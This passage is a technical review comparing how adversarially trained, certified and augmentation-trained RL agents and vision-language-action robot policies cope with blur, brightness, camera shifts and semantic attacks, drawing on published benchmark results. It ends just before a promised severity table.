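SA-DQN beats DQN in five of the eight comparisons, ties in one and loses in two. Most of the gaps are small. The exceptions are brightness and contrast in Pong, where SA-DQN won its games and DQN lost every point, and blur in Freeway, where SA-DQN scored about 50% more than DQN. Its clearest loss is under rotation in Freeway, where it scored 5.6 points less than DQN.

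The brightness result is the opposite of what Korkmaz's sweep found. Sun and colleagues don't report how much they changed brightness and contrast, so the two results may come from different parts of the range. Increasing contrast could also affect an agent differently from a brightness offset alone. The effect of adversarial training on robustness to brightness remains open until somebody tests both kinds of agent with the same sweep in several games.

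The two research groups' results agree more closely for blur, where SA training had a large advantage in BankHeist and Freeway and a small one in Pong. Neither group found a substantial benefit under rotation or shifts. Korkmaz's agents lost nearly all their performance, and SA-DQN did worse than DQN in Freeway.

These scores have a standard deviation of zero in 15 of the 16 cells with a corruption. Repeated runs ended in exactly the same score, so each of those numbers may amount to a single game. SA-DQN's clean score is also missing. If it is below 34.1 in Freeway, part of SA-DQN's deficit under rotation was not caused by the rotation.

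Sun and colleagues see these corruptions as evidence that methods such as SA-DQN are brittle, but plain DQN was at least as brittle in Pong. A different kind of defence, DMBP, beat both agents in all eight comparisons. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, to reconstruct the true image from the corrupted one and the recent history. DMBP scored between 14.6 and 20 in Pong, although its diffusion model was trained only on clean images.

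DMBP handled the larger corruptions from Korkmaz's Pong tests only after the researchers fine-tuned the diffusion model on randomly rotated and shifted images. It then scored 20 under a 3° rotation and 18.8 under a shift of 2 and 1 pixels. The researchers also dispute Korkmaz's claim that these changes are imperceptible, since a person can easily see a 3° rotation in Pong. DMBP provides no certificate, but its scores show that the corrupted images still contained enough information to play well.

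Results for another diffusion-based agent, DP-DQN, show that resistance to ℓ∞ errors may be a poor predictor of resistance to geometric changes. In Freeway, a standard gradient attack with a radius of 15/255 changed the agent's action at 3.2% of steps, while a 1° rotation changed it at 26.9% and a one-pixel shift at 22.1%. The final scores differed much less (29.0 under the attack, 27.2 under rotation and 26.8 under the shift), so many of the changed actions evidently did little harm.

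### Attacks that change what the image shows

In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues test SHIFT, an attack that changes what an image shows instead of adding noise to it. One version, SHIFT-O, might erase a pedestrian from a crossing and leave the rest of the street unchanged. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a consistent but imaginary journey, in which the car has already passed the crossing.

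The researchers attacked SA-DQN and two agents that Korkmaz did not test, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN. The table gives the scores under SHIFT-O in Freeway and in AirSim, a driving simulator. The attacker changes every image or a quarter of them.

| Agent | Freeway, every image | Freeway, a quarter | AirSim, every image | AirSim, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.2 | 19.6 | 9.8 | 20.8 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 27.6 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
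| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 26.8 | 5.2 | 20.7 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 20.8 | 0.9 | 20.7 |

Without an attack, the plain DQN scored 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim. In Freeway, all three robust agents did much better than DQN when the attacker changed every image. In AirSim, all three did worse, although WocaR-DQN's score varied too much between runs to establish a real difference from DQN.

The agents differ less clearly in the other games. In Pong, all four scored between −21 and −20 under both versions of SHIFT. In BankHeist, where a plain DQN scores 680 without an attack, none of them scored above 12 when SHIFT-O changed every image. In RoadRunner, when the attacker changed a quarter of the images, SA-DQN scored 2,820 and plain DQN 160, both well below the 13,500 that a plain DQN scores without an attack.

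The Freeway comparison is not quite fair. SHIFT has a setting that controls how strongly it pushes each image towards one that harms the agent, and raising it makes the attack more effective. In Freeway, this setting was 6 against plain DQN and 4.5 against SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, so part of the gap between 1.2 and 19.4 may come from a stronger attack on DQN. In AirSim, the setting was the same for every agent.

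The AirSim results have a different problem, which is that they include a clean score only for plain DQN. When the attacker changed only a quarter of the images, DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN all recovered to about 21, but SA-DQN rose only from 5.4 to 6.7. This may be because SA-DQN drives badly even on unaltered images, in which case its low score under attack is weak evidence about its robustness.

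Even a fair version of this experiment would be weak evidence about natural faults, because a fault such as mud on a lens isn't designed to mislead the agent or timed to do the most harm. SHIFT uses the agent's own action values to find images that lead it to a bad action. When the attacker may change only a quarter of the images, SHIFT changes those where the choice of action matters most.

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) disturbed the readings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with errors between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent lost more reward when a language model picked the errors than when they were random values from the same range.

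An attack that uses the agent's own values also makes comparisons between agents harder to interpret. SHIFT computes different images for DQN and SA-DQN, tailored to each agent's weaknesses, while fog is the same for both. The agent that does better under tailored attacks won't necessarily do better in fog.

SHIFT can still show what a natural fault might do. If a camera freezes just before a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, the agent sees an empty crossing, much as it would if SHIFT-O had erased the pedestrian. An agent that drives on in one case will probably drive on in the other. The attack can't show how often such failures occur, or how agents would rank if the camera froze at a random moment.

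### Bias, freezing and delay in robustness benchmarks

Robust Gymnasium is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, mostly with simulated robots, on which researchers can compare methods. They can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment, at every step or only at some.

Gu and colleagues name sensor noise and time delays as reasons observations may be wrong, but they describe only two kinds of observation disturbance, random noise and errors picked by an adversary. Their formula for a disturbed observation, $\tilde s_t = D(s_t)$, depends only on the present state, so a user would have to add memory to simulate a frozen or delayed reading.

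A constant bias fits the formula because it is equivalent to random noise with a nonzero average. The random errors in the Ant test had an average of 0.5, so that test combined noise with a bias. However, the agent was a standard one, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for robots. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO's performance fell quickly as noise with an average of zero grew, especially if the agent had trained without noise.

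The benchmark tests also include ATLA, the method from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, in which an agent trains alternately with an adversary that learns to falsify its observations. Gu and colleagues tested ATLA only on changes to the environment, such as a door at a different distance with its handle at a different height. ATLA did worse than a method designed for such changes, but these tests don't measure how well it handles faulty readings. The benchmark tests did not include any of the certified DQN agents.

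A newer benchmark, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), simulates attacks but no sensor faults. It combines six standard agents with three gradient-based attacks and seven defences that process each observation before the agent receives it. Including the cases without an attack or a defence, this gives 192 combinations and 115,200 episodes. The tasks are LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings, and Highway, a driving task with 25 readings. *RoAd-RL* leaves adversarial training and certified methods to future work.

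Two of their defences nevertheless produce something close to a sensor fault. One replaces suspicious observations with the most recent one that seemed clean, so a false alarm leaves the agent with an old reading, as a stuck sensor would. The other averages the last three observations, so the agent's input lags by about one step.

Both defences harmed one of the driving agents far more than the attacks did. The agent was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions such as steering. Under attack, it kept 100% of its normal score without a defence, but only 53% with averaging and 17% with the detector.

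The effect depends on the task. In LunarLander, averaging raised the SAC agent's score under the same attack from 59% to 75% of normal, while the detector pushed the DQN agent's total reward below zero. Mohan and colleagues attribute the losses to distorted observations in general but did not test old or delayed readings separately. Still, the driving result suggests that an agent can be immune to small worst-case errors yet depend heavily on fresh readings.

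### Which comparisons exist

The table covers the experiments in these four papers. A dash means that none of them compared that kind of agent with a standard one under that disturbance. The papers also don't compare agents that work from joint angles and speeds, such as the robustly trained walking robots, with standard agents when readings are faulty.

| Disturbance | SA-DQN or SA-DDQN against standard | RADIAL against standard | WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN against standard |
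|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | much better in BankHeist and Freeway, slightly better in Pong | better in Pong, no difference in BankHeist | – |
| Brightness and contrast together | better in BankHeist; better in one Pong test, no difference in the other; slightly better in Freeway | near-total loss for both | – |
| Brightness offset of 3.1 to 20 | one adversarially trained agent did far worse, either SA-DDQN or RADIAL | see SA-DDQN | – |
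| Rotation and shift | near-total loss for both in BankHeist and Pong, worse in Freeway | near-total loss for both | – |
| Perspective change, compression artefacts | near-total loss for both | near-total loss for both | – |
| Deliberate change of content at every step (SHIFT-O) | better in Freeway under a weaker attack, worse in AirSim | – | better in Freeway under a weaker attack, worse in AirSim |
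| Constant bias or drift | – | – | – |
| Frozen sensor | – | – | – |
| Sensor dropout | – | – | – |
| Latency | – | – | – |

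## Why might training against small perturbations weaken an agent elsewhere?

Training against small perturbations could plausibly weaken an agent elsewhere in three ways. It may shift the network's sensitivity from fine detail to broad patterns, teach it to ignore changes that matter, or narrow the gaps between the values it assigns to different actions. Only the first effect has been measured in game-playing agents, and the results support it only in part. The evidence for the second comes from image classifiers, and the third is still mostly conjecture.

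### Fine detail and broad patterns

Any image is a sum of wave-like patterns of light and dark. A pattern with a low spatial frequency changes slowly across the image, and one with a high spatial frequency changes from pixel to pixel. A row of pixels that reads 101, 99, 101, 99 alternates around its average at the highest possible frequency, while a row that climbs gradually from 90 to 110 consists mostly of low frequencies. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it removes the alternation but barely changes the gradual climb. A uniform increase in brightness has a frequency of zero.

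Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared classifiers on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. They added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always with the same ℓ2 length, and counted the errors. The standard classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained classifier resisted high frequencies far better but did worse at the very lowest. When they added noise made up of only the lowest frequencies, the standard classifier had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

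They then tested both classifiers on common corruptions. The last two columns show the difference between each classifier's clean accuracy and its accuracy on the corrupted images.

| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Points lost, standard | Points lost, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | – | – |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 28.5 | 4.5 |
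| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 23.5 | 5.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 6.3 | 14.6 |

The accuracies fit the frequency explanation, since noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and changes of contrast mostly affect low ones. But the adversarially trained classifier was already 9 points worse on clean images, which accounts for its whole deficit under brightness and contrast. It lost fewer points than the standard classifier under those two corruptions, and clearly lost more only under fog.

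The shift towards broad patterns probably happens because fine texture is faint. An error of a few grey levels per pixel can erase or imitate it, so training against such small errors penalises a network for relying on it. The network comes to depend instead on broad patterns, which are usually much stronger and survive these errors, but fog reduces their contrast.

A bias towards low frequencies is enough to cause much the same trade-off, even without adversarial training. When Yin and colleagues put a filter that removed high frequencies in front of a classifier, its accuracy rose from 73% to 89% under Gaussian blur but fell from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% under changes of contrast.

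Sensitivity to low frequencies is not the whole problem, however, because training with low-frequency noise can make a classifier less accurate in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the thickest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. They suspect that networks cope much better with losing fine detail than with losing broad patterns, because natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to achieve than robustness to noise or blur.

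### Frequencies in Atari agents

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, looked for the same shift in agents. Korkmaz searched for the smallest image change that made each of two agents, a standard double DQN and an SA-DDQN, switch actions, and kept only changes below 1/255 per pixel. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that worked on SA-DDQN had less of their energy at high frequencies and more at low ones than those that worked on the double DQN.

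A valid certificate rules out any such change, so the attack can have succeeded only at steps that had no certificate. Korkmaz, however, describes the attack as overcoming the certified defence.

The measurement locates an agent's weakest point but doesn't show how weak the agent is there. If training removed an agent's sensitivity to fine detail and left its sensitivity to broad patterns unchanged, the smallest harmful change would still move to low frequencies, even though the agent would be no worse in fog than before. Korkmaz concludes only that adversarially trained agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

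In the 2023 paper, Korkmaz uses frequency to explain why adversarially trained agents failed under natural corruptions. The evidence is a set of spectra showing how much of each frequency the corrupted images contain. These spectra don't show how the agents responded to the corruptions, and they are poorly suited to geometric changes. Moving an image sideways changes the position of its wave patterns but not their strength, so apart from effects at the edges, a shifted image has the same spectrum as the original. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the spectrum of the difference between the original and corrupted images.

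The scores only partly fit the frequency explanation. As it predicts, blur in BankHeist barely hurt SA-DDQN and ruined the standard agent. But blur also ruined RADIAL, which should have gained the same protection. The change in brightness and contrast should have hurt SA-DDQN more than the standard agent, yet SA-DDQN kept slightly more of its score.

In Korkmaz's brightness sweep, an adversarially trained agent collapsed at small offsets, which fits the idea that training against small perturbations can weaken an agent elsewhere. The 2025 Pong results from Sun and colleagues do not fit this idea, since SA-DQN withstood a change in brightness and contrast that made the plain DQN lose every point.

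An ℓ∞ ball contains low-frequency changes as well as fine noise. Brightening the whole image by one grey level, for example, stays within a ball of radius 1/255, so the training covers it. If these agents are unusually weak at low frequencies, the weakness must show up mainly beyond the training radius, as it did in the brightness sweep.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also fail by reacting too little to changes in its input. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that ordinary classifiers ignore many changes that alter what an image depicts, and attributed this to the usual training loss, not adversarial training. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial training makes the problem worse. It gives the extreme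 example of a classifier that is perfectly robust but useless because it gives every image the same answer.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on a certified classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, a proof showed that changing each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not alter the classifier's answer. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. Human judges usually saw the new digit, but the classifier agreed with them on only 12% of the edited images. Where the proof applied, it correctly guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same, even when the edit had made that answer wrong.

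Classifiers trained with a larger radius missed such changes more often. Even those trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended classifier. The insensitivity also extended beyond the training radius. A classifier trained with a radius of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

In a video game, the object that matters may be tiny. Suppose a white ball covers 2 by 2 pixels of a black 84-by-84 screen. Erasing it changes four pixels by the full brightness range, an ℓ2 distance of 2. Brightening the whole screen by seven grey levels, which is hard to see, has an ℓ2 distance of 2.3. An ℓ2 certificate that covers this brightening therefore also covers erasing the ball, so the agent must choose the same action whether or not the ball is there. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this conflict arises under the ℓ2 norm in any set of images with small objects.

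The Atari agents were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, usually with a radius of 1/255, or one grey level per pixel. Erasing the white ball changes pixels by far more than that, so their certificates don't force them to ignore it. The digit classifier's radius of 0.4 was about 100 times as large. When contrast is low, though, even a radius of 1/255 can cover a change that matters. If a pedestrian is 50 grey levels darker than the road and fog lets through 2% of the scene's light, the two differ by only one grey level in the camera image. A certificate of radius 1/255 around that image then requires the car to act the same whether or not the pedestrian is there.

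Excess invariance can't explain why an agent's performance collapses when the screen gets slightly brighter. The game is the same, so the agent should act as before, and its mistake is to react too much. Excess invariance could explain why an agent misses an object, but the evidence for it comes from classifiers.

Another of Korkmaz's 2021 experiments provides tentative evidence about agents. Korkmaz blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded how much value the agent lost if the blackout made it choose a different action. Korkmaz then measured how widely the losses were spread across pixels by dividing their sum by the square root of the sum of their squares. If N pixels cause equal losses and the rest cause none, this ratio is √N, so squaring the published ratios gives a rough estimate of how many pixels matter.

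| Game | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |

In all four games, the adversarially trained agent's losses were concentrated on far fewer pixels than the standard agent's. Such an agent might ignore a speck of dirt almost anywhere on the lens but fail if the speck covered one of those few pixels. In Freeway, those pixels formed a regular grid, whereas the standard agent's were in the part of the screen where it plays. Ignoring most of the screen isn't necessarily a fault, since most of it may be irrelevant. The ratio also doesn't measure how large the losses were.

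### Smaller gaps between action values

A DQN switches actions when an error in the image closes the gap between its two highest action values. Let g be that gap, and let L be the most that either value can change per grey level of a particular kind of error. The action is then safe as long as the size δ of the error satisfies

$$2L\,\delta < g.$$

Adversarial training lowers L for the errors it covers. If it also lowers g, the agent may become more fragile to other errors. Suppose a standard agent has a gap of g = 10 and L = 1 for both noise and brightness, so its action is safe up to 5 grey levels of either. An adversarially trained agent with g = 1 might have L = 0.05 for noise and 0.25 for brightness. It would be safe up to 10 levels of noise but only 2 of brightness, even though its action values are only a quarter as sensitive to brightness as the standard agent's.

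The training losses make this possible. SA-DDQN's penalty stops falling once the preferred action's lead in value reaches the small constant c, so it does not encourage a larger lead. RADIAL's penalty is smaller when two action values are close, so a network could reduce it by moving the values together, unless the training code treats the difference as fixed. In both methods, the ordinary Q-learning loss counteracts these effects because it penalizes inaccurate values.

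Korkmaz cites their own earlier work, in which adversarially trained agents learned inaccurate and inconsistent action values. But inaccurate values aren't necessarily closer together, and neither the 2023 paper nor the 2021 study of frequencies reports the gaps between them. A direct test would measure g and L for both kinds of agent on the same frames, then check whether they predict the brightness at which each agent fails.

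A simpler possible explanation is that the training lowers performance even on clean inputs. That accounts for the CIFAR-10 classifier's deficit under brightness changes, but it can't by itself account for Korkmaz's results on agents, because impact is measured relative to each agent's own clean score.

### The size of the training radius

Adversarial training can improve a network's average accuracy on corrupted images when the perturbation radius is small. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at several ℓ∞ radii and averaged their accuracy over 15 corruptions. Standard training gave 74.5%, a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the commonly used radius of 8/255 gave 73.8%. They argue that earlier studies found no benefit because those studies used existing robust classifiers without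 adjusting the radius.

Training with a larger radius protects against more errors but lowers accuracy on clean images, and if it falls too far, accuracy on corrupted images falls too. At a radius of 1/255, clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points, compared with 9 for the adversarially trained classifier of Yin and colleagues. Training also helped against corruptions much larger than the radius used. With ℓ2 training, the best radius was 0.1, although typical corruptions were about ten times as large.

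The average hides large differences between corruptions. The table gives accuracy after training at different ℓ2 radii.

| Corruption | No adversarial training | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
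| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Accuracy in fog and under changes of contrast fell at every training radius, including the smallest. At a radius of 0.1, it fell by 11 points in fog and 13 under changes of contrast, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.5, so these classifiers had become more sensitive to both. The choice of radius can explain why studies disagree about the average, but choosing it well doesn't remove the weakness in fog, so the best radius in this table for a camera used mostly in fog is zero.

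The gain also depends on the images. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the best ℓ∞ training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to only 47.7%, and the best ℓ2 training raised it to 48.4%.

The radius does not explain the results on agents either, since SA-DDQN trains at 1/255, the same radius that worked best for Kireev and colleagues. Its training may still be harsher, because Kireev and colleagues used a quick gradient attack, which can miss the worst image in the ball, whereas SA-DDQN can train with an upper bound that overestimates the damage. Such a bound penalises the network for errors that no image in the ball could cause, much as a larger radius would.

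In more recent work, Windmann and colleagues trained forecasting networks against ℓ∞ attacks, and the training worked well where noise, offsets and similar faults did the most damage. A constant offset has zero frequency over time, so a general weakness at low frequencies should have shown up there. But these networks take sensor readings as input, not images. To learn whether the radius matters for agents, researchers would need to train the same agent at several radii, with both gradient attacks and bounds, and compare the results under blur, fog and changes in brightness.

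## What happens when the background, lighting or camera changes?

Policies that act on camera images often fail when the scene differs from the training scene, and moving the camera usually lowers performance more than changing the lighting. The methods in this section do not train against an ℓp ball, but their results show how natural corruptions affect standard policies and which other kinds of training help. Nearly all of the evidence comes from simulation.

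### Distractors in reinforcement learning

Before 2025, most of this research used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker and a pole on a cart. The agent receives rendered images and can get a return of up to 1,000 per episode. In the original suite, the background, colours and camera never change, so an agent can score well while relying on details irrelevant to the task.

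In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) changed all three by playing real video behind the body, shifting its colours and moving the camera, either once per episode or continuously. The methods they tested did poorly, and returns fell further as the distractions grew stronger. Combining distractions lowered returns more than expected from their separate effects.

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, from Hansen and Wang's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), is a narrower test in which the agent trains in the unaltered suite, then faces random colours or video backgrounds with no chance to adapt. In the harder video setting, the video also covers the floor, which removes a visual reference for the body's own motion.

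### Training on altered images

One remedy, called augmentation, is to alter the training images at random, for instance by recolouring them or blending in unrelated photographs. Unlike adversarial training, augmentation uses large changes of a kind the developer chooses.

Augmentation can make Q-learning unstable. The agent learns the value of an action from a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the network values the clean next image at 100, the target is 100. But if the network values altered copies of that image at anything from 60 to 110, the target for the same event also varies from about 60 to 110, depending on which copy the program drew.

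*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) introduces SVEA, a method that removes this source of noise. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a past observation o, the action a, the reward r and the next observation o′.
2. Compute the target from the clean next image only, $y = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(o',a')$, where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network.
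3. Make an altered copy $o^{\text{aug}}$ of the first image.
4. Push the values of both images towards the same target by reducing $\tfrac12[Q(o,a)-y]^2+\tfrac12[Q(o^{\text{aug}},a)-y]^2$.

In the example, the clean and the altered image both get the label 100, so the network learns that the alteration doesn't matter.

SVEA works much better for changes in colour and texture than for changes in geometry. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) traces this limit to an assumption in SVEA's training method. For continuous actions, SVEA trains a separate policy network on clean images only, and assumes that the shared image encoder will produce the same features for clean and altered images. This is plausible when an object changes colour but stays in place, and much less so when the whole image rotates or shifts.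 SADA, the method the paper proposes, also trains the policy network on altered images, but still computes the training targets from clean ones. On an extended version of the benchmark that includes rotated and shifted images, SADA was more stable and generalised better than SVEA.

Augmentation also requires a designer to guess what will change. For example, training an agent on random colours does not prepare it for a camera that is knocked sideways.

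### Keeping only what predicts reward

Another remedy tries to avoid that guess by grouping observations that are bisimilar, meaning that they lead to the same rewards now and in the future, whatever they look like. A walker in front of a beach and the same walker in front of a street are bisimilar, so the agent could treat the two images as one.

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), from *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Amy Zhang, Rowan McAllister and colleagues, 2020), trains an encoder that turns each image into a short list of numbers z. It takes pairs of past observations and adjusts the encoder until

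$$\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1 \approx |r_i-r_j| + \gamma\,W(P_i,P_j).$$

The left side is the distance between the two codes. On the right, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are a learned model's predictions of the next codes, and W measures how far apart those predictions are. For the walker on the beach and in the street, both terms on the right are 0, so training pulls the codes together. If one walker is upright and earns 1 while the other has fallen and earns 0, their rewards differ by 1. If their predicted next codes are 2 apart, their current codes should then be 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98 apart.

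The method depends heavily on the reward. If a task gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal, nearly every pair of images has a reward difference of 0. An encoder that gives every image the same code then satisfies the equation for those pairs, but is useless for control. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) found that sparse rewards make the codes unstable, and proposed corrections.

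DBC also needs varied training images. If they all have the same background, the equation doesn't constrain how the encoder treats a different one. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) compared such methods with a simple baseline that used neither augmentation nor bisimulation. Several of the more elaborate methods did no better than the baseline in scenes with distractions, and the methods' ranking depended on features of the task, such as how often it gave a reward.

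### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It learns mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so it has no reward signal to help it learn which parts of its input matter. Its developers rely instead on large amounts of varied pretraining data.

LIBERO is a common test with 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns these into 10,030 altered tasks with seven kinds of change: camera viewpoint, light, background, image noise (including blur and other distortions), object layout, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. The camera may move up to twice as far away, swing around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turn on the spot by 2° to 10°. The light may differ in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.

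On the original tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 76.5% of the time and its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, 97.1%. OpenVLA almost never succeeded when the camera changed and seldom did when the lighting changed. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only a little when the lighting changed, but much more when the camera did.

Models from 2026 do better overall, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model of the same name and compares it with earlier ones, including π0.5 and Cosmos Policy. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026) describe two other new models. The table gives success rates for models that were not trained on the altered scenes.

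| Model | Camera | Light | Noise | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 0.8% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 56.4% | 88.7% | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| π0.5 (2025) | 75.4% | 96.9% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| Cosmos Policy (2026) | 75.8% | 96.5% | 92.7% | 82.2% |
| PLaW-VLA (2026) | 41.5% | 93.1% | 55.2% | 72.7% |
| Leap-VLA (2026) | 77.2% | 53.5% | 82.6% | 69.2% |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 60.9% | 86.8% | 96.4% | 87.8% |

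ΔWAM's total is hard to reconcile with its seven category scores, whose simple average is 83.4%. Two other models reach similar totals. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% overall but only 58.1% under camera changes. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a model that receives a demonstration of the task along with the instruction. Its largest gain over a comparable model was 23.5 points, under camera changes. Both models already scored close to the maximum under lighting and background changes.

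Small differences between these scores mean little. Fei and colleagues measured 13.8% for the model π0 under camera changes, but the comparison in *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of π0 at 61.0%. This 47-point gap between two evaluations of a model with the same name is larger than most gaps between different models.

Some newer systems are world-action models, which also learn to predict future images. *OpenWAM* (2026) finds that vision-language-action models cope better than these models do with unfamiliar conditions, including those in LIBERO-Plus. The architecture may matter less than training choices, though. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, kept one model's architecture fixed and trained it to predict a compact encoding of the future image instead of the image itself. Its success rate on a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus rose from 65.3% to 80.0%.

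### Why moving the camera tends to hurt more

A change in lighting alters the pixel values but leaves every object in the same place in the image. Moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room, and the robot needs that correspondence to reach for things.

Suppose a camera with a 45° field of view produces images 224 pixels wide. If someone turns it by 5°, everything in the image moves by about 25 pixels. At a distance of 1 m, 5° corresponds to about 9 cm, so a policy that had learned a fixed link between pixels and positions would reach that far to one side of the object and miss it.

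LIBERO's demonstrations all come from the same fixed viewpoint, so a policy can learn to link positions in the image to arm movements without being penalised in training. Fei and colleagues found signs that policies do this. Several models succeeded only slightly less often when extra objects appeared, but much less often when the target object was in a new position, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach.

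*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports success rates by type of camera movement. A policy trained only on the normal view succeeded 45.7% of the time when the camera turned on the spot, 13.2% when it moved around the scene, and 1.1% when its distance from the scene changed. Its overall success rate under camera changes was 16.8%.

Training on more varied views removes most of this loss. Training on LIBERO-Plus's camera data raised success under camera changes to 74.7%, but lowered success from the normal viewpoint from 91.1% to 78.7%. The researchers then rendered the same moments from two viewpoints and penalised the policy for choosing different actions, which raised success to 87.2% under camera changes and 94.2% from the normal viewpoint. Training on the same pairs without the penalty gave 79.8% under camera changes, so the penalty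 accounts for 7.4 points of that gain.

Other groups report equally large gains. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, and its success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *ZimaBlue* reports a rise from 58.1% to 95.4% after similar training. In both cases the same pipeline generated the training and test scenes, so the results show that the networks can learn to handle these viewpoints but don't show whether they would handle a kind of camera change missing from the training data.

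A second camera also helps. OpenVLA-OFT uses one camera that watches the scene and another on the robot's wrist. Under camera changes, it succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a version without the wrist camera. Under lighting changes, the figures were 88.7% and 76.8%. Fei and colleagues credit the wrist camera with much of the resistance to lighting changes, but it helped far more against changes of viewpoint, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera and the wrist camera keeps the view it had in training.

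The tendency has exceptions. Leap-VLA succeeded 77.2% of the time when the camera changed but only 53.5% when the lighting changed. The researchers think the policy relies on geometry and motion but has adapted too closely to the colours and brightness of its training images. OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, did badly under both changes.

The size of the gap also depends on how far the testers moved the camera and how much they changed the light, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. *RoboSeed* (2026) measured 65.7% for camera changes and 94.9% for light changes with a version of the model ABot-M0, but it warns that the categories differ in difficulty and that the comparison does not establish a cause.

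### How the damage grows with severity

A single average doesn't show whether a policy fails gradually or all at once, so *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at three levels of severity. Four of its visual changes are especially relevant here.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, share of the image that a mask covers | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Shadow, remaining strength of the main light | 90% | 64% | 34% |
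| Camera shake, largest rotation | 0.7° | 2.8° | 8.4° |
| Camera shift, largest rotation and movement | 5° and 1 cm | 10° and 3 cm | 15° and 5 cm |

The next table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models, in the order mild, medium, strong. "Clean" is the success rate on unaltered tasks.

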